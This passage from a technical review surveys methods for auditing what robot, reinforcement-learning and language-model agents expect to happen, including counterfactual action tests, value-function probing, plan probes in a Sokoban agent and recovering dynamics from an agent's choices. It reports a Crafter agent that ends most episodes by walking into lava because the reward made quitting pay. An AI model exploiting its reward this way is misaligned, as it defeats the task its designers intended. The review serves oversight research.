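In a second simulator, a robot finger pushes a block whose mass and friction change between training and testing. A model trained from scratch with the new loss predicted effects with about 20% less error than the control, but its ordinary predictions had about 51% more error. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided this increase and reduced the error in predicted effects by 13%. In a separate planning study, the method's success rate was within three percentage points of the original planner's.

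Resani and Shi also found a limit that depends on the camera's frame rate. In a simulated system where objects affect one another in a ring, the model learned the links from which object responded first. Its F1 score for the links was 0.999 with one step of influence per observation, but fell to 0.549 with two steps and 0.337 with four, while ordinary prediction error barely changed. If the arm pushes the block and the block hits the cup between two frames, the recording looks the same as one in which the arm hit both, so an auditor could learn that the push toppled the cup but not whether the arm or the block hit it.

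The method needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. With a physical robot, nobody can put the cup back in exactly the same position with the same tiny vibrations, so differences between repeated trials include noise and may be biased.

### Comparing the futures of different actions

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor gives the model the same starting situation with two different actions and checks whether the predicted futures differ in the right way. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose an error measure for this. If $\Delta$ is the true change in the outcome when the action changes slightly, and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the model predicts, the error is

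$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Suppose a slightly different push would leave the block 4 centimetres further to the right. A model that predicts a difference of 3 centimetres has an error of 0.25. A model that predicts the same future for both pushes has $\hat\Delta = 0$ and an error of 1. One that predicts 4 centimetres to the left has an error of 2, so a model that responds strongly to the change in push can have a larger error than one that ignores it.

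A model trained in the ordinary way may nearly ignore the action, because most of a scene stays the same from one frame to the next and the model can often predict the rest from past frames. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) calls this reliance on regularities in the data "visual inertia". Expert recordings can also let the model predict without using the action. If the expert always pushes a block towards its outline, the model can predict where the block will go from its position alone. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested for this by holding the state fixed and swapping in other actions. Models responded less to the swap in regions of the state space associated with the expert's goal-directed behaviour.

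If two actions lead to different outcomes, a model that ignores the action can't predict both outcomes accurately. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this for any such model. For example, suppose one push always topples a cup, another always leaves it standing, and an auditor asks about each equally often. The best forecast that ignores the push gives a 50% chance of toppling in both cases, and its average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An accurate action-conditioned model would have a divergence of zero.

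A model can be right to predict nearly the same future for different actions. If the fingertip is far from the block, for example, all small movements should leave the block where it is. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the true effects differ or choose actions whose effects are obviously different. *ActSWM* (2026) adds that when the consequences differ, the predicted futures should remain distinguishable over several steps, since a model's predictions might reflect an action at first and then stop reflecting it.

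Gaggar and colleagues measured the effect of training data on the AP error in two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg. They took a released TD-MPC2 model and retrained only its transition model, using 100,000 interactions of three kinds. One dataset covered the workspace in a uniform grid, another contained expert behaviour, and the third added random noise to the expert's actions. The models trained on expert data with and without noise predicted the state about equally well, but the noise made the predicted effects of actions about 16% more accurate for pushing and 48% more accurate for peg insertion. The model trained on the uniform grid did worst on both measures, perhaps because the grid spread a limited number of interactions too thinly.

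The measure misses errors that are the same under both actions. If a model places the block 10 centimetres too far right each time, the error cancels in the difference. An auditor should therefore report AP together with ordinary accuracy. The test also needs exact resets to compare two actions from the same state, so Gaggar and colleagues could run it only in simulation. They leave open how closely the score is related to success in planning.

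### When the model receives the wrong action

A model can fail a counterfactual audit because the test software describes the action incorrectly. In *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026) found such an error in the released code for Navigation World Models (NWM), a system that predicts what a mobile robot's camera will see. The training code described each movement relative to the robot's current direction, while the evaluation code used its direction at the start of the run. After a 90-degree left turn, the evaluation code would therefore describe a metre forward as a metre to the left. It also left out a constant offset after the first movement and handled large turns differently. The two versions agreed on the first movement, so a one-step test would not have revealed the mismatch.

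Correcting the inputs reduced the average visual prediction error by 42% without retraining. In another test, the researchers generated five futures for each of 50 recordings, one from the recorded actions and four from the actions of other runs. The future from the recorded actions was closest to the real final image in 15 cases with the faulty inputs, not far above the 10 expected by chance, and in 40 cases with the corrected inputs. An auditor using the original code might have concluded that the model largely ignored the actions it was given.

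Correcting only the offset increased the error, because the reference direction was still wrong. After the full repair, one competing system's apparent lead disappeared, and another's became too small to detect.

A model can also fail when an action is written in a new numerical form that contains nearly the same information. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), changing the form of the same commanded motion reduced a model's success at choosing the right action for a goal from 53% to 15%, although each form could be reconstructed from the other with an R-squared of 0.996.

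An auditor who recomputes predictions from logged actions therefore has to encode the actions exactly as the robot's planner did. ActRosetta, a tool from Apon and colleagues, runs the training and evaluation encoders on the same test paths. In its final test of 240 pairs of encoders, it detected all 91 pairs that differed and identified the exact differences in 73 of them.

A lower prediction error doesn't prove that actions are encoded correctly. In a small test of DrivingWorld, a driving model, doubling the commanded distance slightly improved the predictions. Apon and colleagues also compared how much predictions changed when they substituted another run's actions with how much they changed under a new random seed. The ratio was 2.25 for NWM on its main dataset but 0.995 for DrivingWorld, so substituting actions changed DrivingWorld's predictions no more than a new seed did. This check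 needs no simulator, but a model can respond clearly to actions and still predict the wrong effects.

### Spotting predictions without support

An overseer can't test every alternative action, but could train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning that their forecasts are unreliable. Plan2Explore uses such disagreement to guide exploration. If five models differ on whether a gentle push topples the cup, the recordings probably don't contain enough information to tell.

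Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models with the same design and data can make the same mistake. Five copies trained on the thousand cup recordings would all predict 82% for slow pushes and 18% for fast ones, and their predictions would get closer as the number of recordings grew. Disagreement can indicate a shortage of data, but it can't reveal a hidden cause that affects all the data.

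An auditor can also measure how far a situation lies from the training data, for example by finding the nearest recorded latent state. This distance has to include the action. The robot that always makes push A has visited its starting state thousands of times, so a distance based on states alone would make a forecast for push B look well supported. The distance also misses anything the encoder leaves out. In the example with the hidden weight, slow and fast pushes are both common, so the auditor would get no warning from it.

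Zhu and colleagues tested related signals without robots. A language model proposes a tool call, such as a request to a booking service, and a language-based world model proposes a revision and predicts its consequences. A rule decides whether to accept the revision. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for two language models, Llama and Qwen. The risk score measures how much the accepted revisions reduced reliability compared with the original call.

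| Acceptance rule | Revisions accepted (Llama, Qwen) | Risk among those accepted (Llama, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100%, 100% | 79%, 86% |
| World model is confident | 99%, 100% | 72%, 82% |
| Repeated outputs agree | 83%, 80% | 68%, 78% |
| *Dual-Frontier* rule | 58%, 58% | 28%, 18% |

The confidence rule rejected almost nothing. The researchers calibrated the *Dual-Frontier* rule on a fifth of the requests, for which they knew the right answers. This gave it an advantage over the confidence and agreement rules, which used fixed thresholds. The agreement rule compares outputs from one world model, so it doesn't test agreement among several separately trained models.

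A third option is to learn from past mistakes. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor to recognise when imagined outcomes look better than the real ones. They used 32,000 pairs, each made up of a video predicted by a world model and a simulator run of the same actions. A reward model scored the predicted video, and the simulator supplied the true quality. The auditor learned to flag cases with a high predicted score, a low true score and a large gap between them.

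The researchers then used the reward model to choose between an existing action sequence and four alternatives in 384 new situations. It selected an alternative 310 times, and 219 of these (71%) turned out worse than the existing sequence. Such optimism is expected when a search picks the option with the best forecast. Adding the auditor and requiring a minimum predicted advantage reduced the replacements to 111, of which 59 (53%) were still worse.

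The auditor's AUROC was 0.77, meaning it gave a severely overrated alternative a higher risk score than one that was not severely overrated 77% of the time. Only 23 of the 310 alternatives were severely overrated. The fifth with the highest risk scores contained 14 of them, so rejecting that fifth would have left 9 in use. When Kong and colleagues trained robot policies on the selected sequences, the policies succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with 75.6% when they selected by consistency and 75.0% when they selected by low uncertainty in the predictions. These differences are small, and each method had only three training runs.

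In a test on a physical robot, using the auditor raised the number of selected sequences that finished cleanly from 35 to 42 out of 60. But the auditor scored recordings of what had happened instead of predicted videos, so the test doesn't show that the auditor can detect false forecasts on real hardware. Kong and colleagues also leave open how much new execution data the auditor would need if the model or the candidate actions changed.

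The value of such an auditor depends on how the executed actions were chosen. If the trials set the arm's speed regardless of the cup's weight, slow pushes would fail far more often than the model predicts, and the auditor could learn to rate those forecasts as unreliable. If it learned from the operator's own recordings instead, the forecasts would match the outcomes, and it would learn to rate them as reliable.

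## Agents with no separate world model

Many agents have no transition model that an auditor could query about the effect of a gentler push. A policy network takes in the camera image and outputs a motor command, sometimes alongside a value function that estimates future reward. Most of these agents learn from reward, but they are relevant here because they show what an auditor loses without a transition model. The auditor has no rollout to decode, no log of rejected plans and no forecast to check against the next image, and has to infer what the agent expects to happen to a cup from its value estimates, internal activity or choices.

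### Recording expected states during training

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the value of the best next action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a^*) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

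Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. An overseer can't tell from a value of 2 in this table where the reward will come from or what will happen on the way.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, proposed keeping a second table next to the first. For each state and action, their *belief map* $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ lists how often the agent expects to pass through every state-action pair from then on, with later visits discounted in the same way as rewards. Its update has the same form, with a visit in place of the reward:

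$$\mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s_{t+1},a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else.

Suppose a robot needs two pushes to move a block to its outline, the first from position A and the second from position B, and receives a reward of 1 for the second. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, with both tables starting at zero. After one run, the map for A contains half a visit to A, the map for B contains half a visit to B, and the values of A and B are 0 and 0.5. Updating A on the second run changes its map to 0.75 visits to A and 0.25 to B, and raises its value to 0.25. The robot actually visits each position once per run. The map therefore records which future states the value estimate has taken into account so far, even when these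 differ from the states the robot will visit.

Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives back the value:

$$\sum_{s',a'} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a']\;R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

In the example, $0.75 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.25$. Yau and colleagues prove that the equation holds throughout training if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action, because it is true at the start and every update changes both sides by the same rule. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start from random weights, but the researchers obtained similar, fuzzier maps with them.

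The equation is a weak check on its own, because many different maps satisfy it. If a fallen cup doesn't affect reward, adding any number of expected visits to "cup fallen" leaves the sum unchanged. The reason to trust the map is that the agent learned it from the same steps as the values. Unlike the value table, the map also records expected visits to states that earn no reward, such as "cup fallen", provided that the agent's description of the state includes the cup.

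Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past games. When the player's cards totalled 7 and the dealer showed a 5, the weaker agent's map gave more weight to eventually exceeding 21 after taking a card than the well-trained agent's did, which explains why the weaker agent tended to stop too early. No single card can take a total of 7 past 21, so the expected loss comes from cards drawn later. Without the map, an auditor would see only a low value for taking a card and could not tell whether the agent expected to exceed 21 or to lose to a better hand.

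The map has to be set up before training ends because the value estimates don't retain this information. Suppose the robot can take the block round the left or the right of the cup, and both routes earn a reward of 2. The starting position then has a value of 2 whichever route the agent's estimate was based on, so no method can recover the route from that value. An auditor with the full table of values and a simulator could follow the highest values, but would learn only what the agent does in the simulator.

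In a task where a cart balances a pole, the two kinds of evidence disagreed. The deterministic simulation gave the same path every time, but the map spread over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent sorting positions and speeds into a few bins, which left it uncertain about what would follow. A developer who had saved every training step in order could replay them to rebuild the map later, but this also requires deciding to save the steps before training ends.

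Belief maps can also be used to compare two actions. In a game where a taxi collects a passenger, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two separate routes of equal value. However, the maps grow quickly with the number of states and actions. The pole task has 162 states and two actions, or 324 pairs, and its full map holds about 105,000 numbers. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, and its map needs nine million. For camera images, Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few named concepts instead. A robot's developer could include "cup fallen", but would have to think of it before training.

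### Changing one fact and watching the value

Someone who receives an agent after training can still test what its value function responds to. Naderi, Akherati and Chen did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (October 2026) with an agent trained by PPO in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to mine a diamond. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each change in its health.

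Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. If the value function had only learned that diamonds go with reward, adding one to the scene would raise the value whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. The researchers took states from just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. They left everything else unchanged and checked whether the version with both had the highest value. The other tests followed the same pattern:

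| Expected order of values | States tested | Order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe above the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe above the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Nearby water adds most value when thirst is high and health low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Nearby cow adds most value when hunger is high and health low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

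If the four values in the diamond test were in random order, the version with both items would rank first 25% of the time, so 95.6% is strong evidence that the value depends on the combination. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains a world model. That conclusion is too strong under the definition used for the systems above, because a value function outputs a single number and does not predict the next state. It could pass the diamond test by learning that a diamond in front of an agent with an iron pickaxe is worth about one point, without representing that the diamond will then disappear from the ground. The tests also provide little evidence of what the agent anticipates further ahead, because the diamond, iron and plant states come from one step before the reward, and the water and cow states from five steps before the agent drank or ate.

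Failing the test doesn't show that the agent lacks the knowledge either. The agent collects stone, which requires a wood pickaxe, in nearly every episode. Yet its value function usually gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the pickaxe, probably because it associates a full inventory with having completed most of the achievements. When the researchers swapped the inventories of early and late scenes from 10,000 episodes, the late inventory lowered the value of both scenes in 89.1% of cases. This association can outweigh the effect that a test is meant to measure.

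The value estimates also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava. Walking into lava carries no penalty, while dying slowly reduces the reward by 0.1 for each point of health lost. Even a health point that the agent later regains is a net loss, because the later reward is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and recovery 20 steps later, the sum is $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{20} \approx -0.018$. Once few achievements remain, continuing can therefore be worth less than the zero the agent gets for stopping. Just before the agent entered the lava, the predicted value was negative in 71.8% of cases, and its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2%. After the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, a newly trained agent no longer ended games this way and got better at the two hardest achievements.

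An overseer monitoring the value could have noticed that the reward gave the agent a reason to end the game. But this explanation is incomplete, because the value was not negative in the remaining 28% of cases. The study also examined only one training run of the original agent.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A policy network's internal activity can contain more than its value estimate. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

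The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network with three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates them three times before each move. Each update is called a tick. No part of the network is designed to predict the next board. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The labels came from what the agent went on to do in the same episode. A probe for one square used only the 32 numbers stored for that square, so it had just 160 weights.

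The probes predicted both facts far better than control probes that received the visible board. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well hardly improved their predictions, so the network appears to store its plan for each square at the matching place in its memory. When the probes' outputs were drawn as arrows on the board, they often formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made most of the moves.

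The routes developed from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way. Over the following ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret such cases as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they picked these examples by inspection and did not measure how often such corrections occur.

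They also made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved steadily during the pause. The agent also solved more levels after pausing, which suggests that the network was improving its plan and not just settling on one, good or bad. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as plans that the probes could read.

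To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the first move of the long route to the square where that route begins. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, and repeated it with random directions of similar length:

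| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's path, probe directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions are an essential control, because they sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases on most layers. Their effect also varied greatly from one set to the next. The probe directions did much better, especially in the third layer, so the network does use this information to choose its moves. However, the researchers repeated the edit to the short route at every step, so the experiment shows that continual editing can steer the agent, but not that a single edit would create a new plan that the agent then follows unaided.

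The result is encouraging for an auditor because it shows that an agent without a prediction module can contain a readable plan before it acts. Sokoban makes this easier than most tasks would, because a push always moves the box exactly one square, so an arrow for the planned push is also a forecast of where the box will be. On a real table, knowing that a robot plans to push a block past a cup would not tell an overseer whether the robot's network represents the cup falling. The study also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but Bush and colleagues leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

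### Forecasting the agent from inside or from a simulation

An overseer who only needs to know what the agent will do can also run the policy in a separately trained world model and watch. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared this approach with reading the agent's internal state, using four Sokoban agents. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned model, DRC behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA, an ordinary policy network, shows no sign of planning.

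For each agent, the researchers trained a network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the agent's next five actions. A forecast counted only if all five were right. The network also had to predict whether the agent would stand on a certain square within five steps. The square was blue but otherwise ordinary, and standing on it earned no reward.

The forecaster predicted MuZero's next five actions correctly 40% of the time from the current board and action alone, and 87% of the time when it also received the plan that MuZero had examined most often in its search. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, while the hidden activity of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activity contained a plan or just a more convenient description of the board. Later experiments by Bush and colleagues support the first explanation, though their agent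 had trained ten times as long.

The blue square, like a cup that carries no point penalty, did not affect the agent's score. Hidden activity did not improve the event forecasts for DRC or IMPALA, probably because reward training did little to make these networks track the square. The plans of MuZero and Thinker did improve the forecasts, but the researchers had trained both agents' world models to reproduce the whole board. The original MuZero learns to predict only what it uses for planning, so this result doesn't show that an auditor could predict such events from the plans of an unmodified MuZero.

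Simulation did best when the learned model was accurate. The researchers ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in world models that had learned to predict the board. The forecaster predicted both actions and events better from these rollouts than from the explicit planners' plans. This is unsurprising, because the models were so accurate that the simulated agents behaved almost exactly like the real ones.

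Chung and colleagues then made the models worse by using a much smaller network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square away from its true position. The small model sometimes predicted that a box would pass through a wall, and the blue square disappeared from its predictions altogether. These changes generally harmed action forecasts less when the forecasts relied on an explicit planner's plans than when they relied on simulation. A planner can choose the same moves even if it predicts the board badly, whereas a simulated policy may behave oddly when the model generates a board unlike any in the policy's training. Neither method was consistently better for forecasting events. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only one agent of each type for these tests.

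This kind of simulation also isn't the agent's own forecast. If a simulated robot knocks over a cup, the overseer gets a useful warning but doesn't learn whether the robot's own network predicted the fall.

### Recovering the dynamics from choices alone

An auditor may have no access to the network's internal activity at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent still determine how its environment behaves. The agent in their theorem is a policy that receives a goal along with the history so far. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and the number of steps is its depth $n$. The theorem assumes the following:

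- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent observes them fully, and the effects of actions don't change over time.
- The agent can get from every state to every other state, and has at least two actions.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. The failure rate $\delta$ is a form of regret, the shortfall compared with the best achievable result.

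Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.4$, the error is at most 0.19 at a depth of 21 and 0.06 at a depth of 201. Even an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ has to reflect the probability to within 0.05 if it can handle goals about 2,000 steps deep. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of terms proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$.

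The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often a cup stays upright after a gentle push, and the robot can always stand a fallen cup up again. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can start with action $a$ and then push the cup $m$ times, with the cup surviving *at most* $k$ pushes. Or it can start with action $b$ and push the cup $m$ times, with the cup surviving *more than* $k$.
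2. Give the policy this goal and record only its first action, which shows which bet it has taken.
3. Raise $k$ one step at a time until the first action changes from $b$ to $a$. Call this value $k^*$.
4. Estimate the probability as $(k^* - \tfrac12)/m$.

Each push takes two steps of the goal, one to reach the right state and act and one for the outcome. With the first action, this makes a depth of $n = 2m+1$. Take $m = 10$ and a true survival rate of 70%. An agent that makes the best choice each time would answer like this:

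| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ survivals | Chance of more than $k$ | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | $b$ |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | $b$ |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | $a$ |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | $a$ |

The agent switches at $k^* = 7$, so the estimate is 0.65. An agent with $\delta = 0.4$ could still choose $b$ at $k = 7$, because 38% is more than 0.6 times 62%. It would then switch at 8, for an estimate of 0.75. The auditor needs only the first action and can get it by querying the policy in software, without dropping a cup.

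Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can choose perfectly for one-step goals without revealing anything about the probabilities of its actions' effects. It only needs to know which action is best, and if all actions have the same effects, any choice is best whatever those effects are.

The probabilities of rare accidents are also hard to recover. If a push topples the cup once in 1,000 times, no falls is the more likely outcome for any goal with fewer than 693 pushes, so the agent should bet on it. A goal with 693 pushes is almost 1,400 steps deep, and an agent that can handle only shorter goals need not distinguish this risk from zero. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also excludes permanent damage. If the cup shatters, the robot can't return to the state before the push, and the theorem no longer applies.

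### The experiment, and whose model it recovers

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which asks the agent to bet on either an unbroken run of one outcome or an unbroken run of its opposite. The environment had 20 states and five actions with random effects. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. These are the average errors in the recovered probabilities:

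| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well from the agents with more training, which suggests that good average performance can be enough for it to work.

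However, these agents were model-based. Each one had estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to plan its actions. The procedure had no access to those estimates, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work on an ordinary policy network. The agents' internal models may also explain why deeper goals stopped helping. With 500 training steps, increasing the depth from 50 to 600 reduced the error by only 0.002. By a depth of 50, the queries had presumably recovered the agent's estimates quite precisely, and the remaining error was in the estimates themselves.

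The theorem measures competence in the real environment and recovers that environment's dynamics, so it doesn't establish anything about the agent's estimates. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A policy that had stored the right first action for each goal would give the same answers as one that predicted every push.

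Cases where the agent is wrong matter most to an overseer. Suppose the cup survives only 50% of pushes, but the robot acts on an internal estimate of 90%. With $m = 10$ it switches at $k^* = 9$, and the procedure returns 0.85, which is close to the robot's estimate but far from the true 0.5. At $k = 8$, the robot bets on more than eight survivals, which happens about 1% of the time, when the other bet would succeed 99% of the time. Its failure rate on that goal is about 0.99, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee about the environment.

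Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs under a different assumption, that the agent has an internal model and its choices are nearly the best ones *according to that model*. The procedure then returns the model's probabilities with the same error bound, so 0.85 would be a good estimate of what the robot expects. But the choices alone don't establish this assumption. The robot could also have an accurate estimate and plan badly, or favour action $b$ for some reason unrelated to the cup. An auditor could look for such a preference by swapping the roles of $a$ and $b$ and repeating the queries.

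The method also requires a policy that can act on goals such as "at most seven of ten". Some research agents accept instructions in temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, but a policy trained only to push a block onto an outline can't be given such a goal. Agents built on language models can be asked almost any question, but their answers raise other problems.

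## Language models as world models learned from text

A language model can predict what will happen to a cup that someone bumps, although it has never had a camera, a robot arm or a reward for keeping cups upright. It learned from text. During pretraining, the model reads passages one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$-\sum_t \ln p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

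If a story reads "she bumped the table and the full cup", a model that gives "tipped" a high probability will usually have a lower loss than one that doesn't. The loss doesn't depend on whether a spill is good or bad, so pretraining is reward-free in the same sense as LeWorldModel's training.

Text, though, mixes actions and observations, which a robot recording lists separately. A language model's probabilities therefore combine what happens after someone bumps a table, what people tend to do next, and what writers bother to mention. Stories presumably contain more cups that fall than cups that wobble and stay upright, so a model could predict stories well and still overestimate the chance that a bumped cup falls.

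Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, including with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning treats the model's tokens as actions and makes high-reward responses more probable. Before this stage, a 30% probability for "falls" estimates how often that word would come next in such a passage. Afterwards, the probability also reflects which responses were rewarded, so an auditor can no longer treat it purely as a forecast.

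### A board recovered from a list of moves

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a model of a hidden state comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves. They didn't give it the rules or show it the board, on which each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. After the model was trained on about 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. The researchers also retrained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on those games. It still almost always predicted legal moves, so it can't have relied on memorised games.

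Nonlinear probes classified each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity, with an error below 2%. The researchers then changed the activity until the probe's output showed a flipped disc, and let the network finish its prediction. The predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the edited board, even for boards that no real game could produce. This evidence comes from the model's predicted moves, not from the probe used to make the edit.

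Linear probes trained with colour labels had done badly, with errors of about 20%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked well when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", because the network represented the discs relative to the player about to move. An auditor who had tried only colour labels would have underestimated how simply the network stored the board.

Othello is a clean test because a list of moves doesn't show which discs have flipped. Models trained on ordinary text are harder to judge because, as Li and colleagues point out, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of things such as geography and social relations. A probe that finds the positions of cities in a language model may therefore reveal only a pattern the network copied from the text.

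### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues challenged the step from good predictions to a coherent model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They studied worlds with a limited number of states, where the state determines which sequences can come next. A coherent model of such a world has to pass two tests:

- *Compression*: if two different sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both.
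- *Distinction*: if two sequences lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are possible after one and impossible after the other only where they belong.

The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and probes recovered the current intersection fairly well. But the models often failed the compression test, treating two routes to the same corner as if they ended in different places. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one model's directions, it included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. Forcing a detour on about 1% of turns cut one model's share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

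A model can predict the next turn accurately despite these faults because many corners allow the same turns. Models trained on random routes were more coherent than those trained on efficient routes. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did not. Skilled behaviour covers fewer situations, which is also a weakness of using expert recordings to train robot models.

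An auditor can adapt the compression test to a language model. "The cup is left of the block" and "the block is right of the cup" describe the same scene, so the model should predict the same effect of a push after either sentence. If the predictions differ, at least one of them depends on the wording.

### Reading concepts through the model's own vocabulary

Unlike a JEPA's latent states, a language model's activity has a built-in connection to words, because it must eventually produce tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used this connection to read concepts that Anthropic's Claude models had not written down.

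At each token position, a transformer carries a list of numbers $h_\ell$ from layer to layer, and the last layer turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers asked how a small change to $h_\ell$ in a middle layer $\ell$ would alter the last layer's numbers at this position and all later ones. They averaged the answer over positions and a thousand ordinary text passages:

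$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The Jacobian lens reads a middle layer by multiplying $h_\ell$ by this matrix and passing the result through the model's own output step. This produces a ranked list of tokens that such activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging across passages picks out concepts the model could generally put into words, rather than whatever one passage happens to call for. The method needs no labels and only one matrix per layer.

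The lens also gives each token a direction in the model's activity, so the researchers can swap two concepts. If the activity were just three numbers, measuring "spider", "ant" and everything else, swapping spider and ant would turn (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7). Real token directions overlap, so the researchers first solve for how much of each is present.

Researchers gave a language model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. This swap took effect in earlier layers than a direct swap of the answers did, so it probably didn't work by inserting the number 6 directly.

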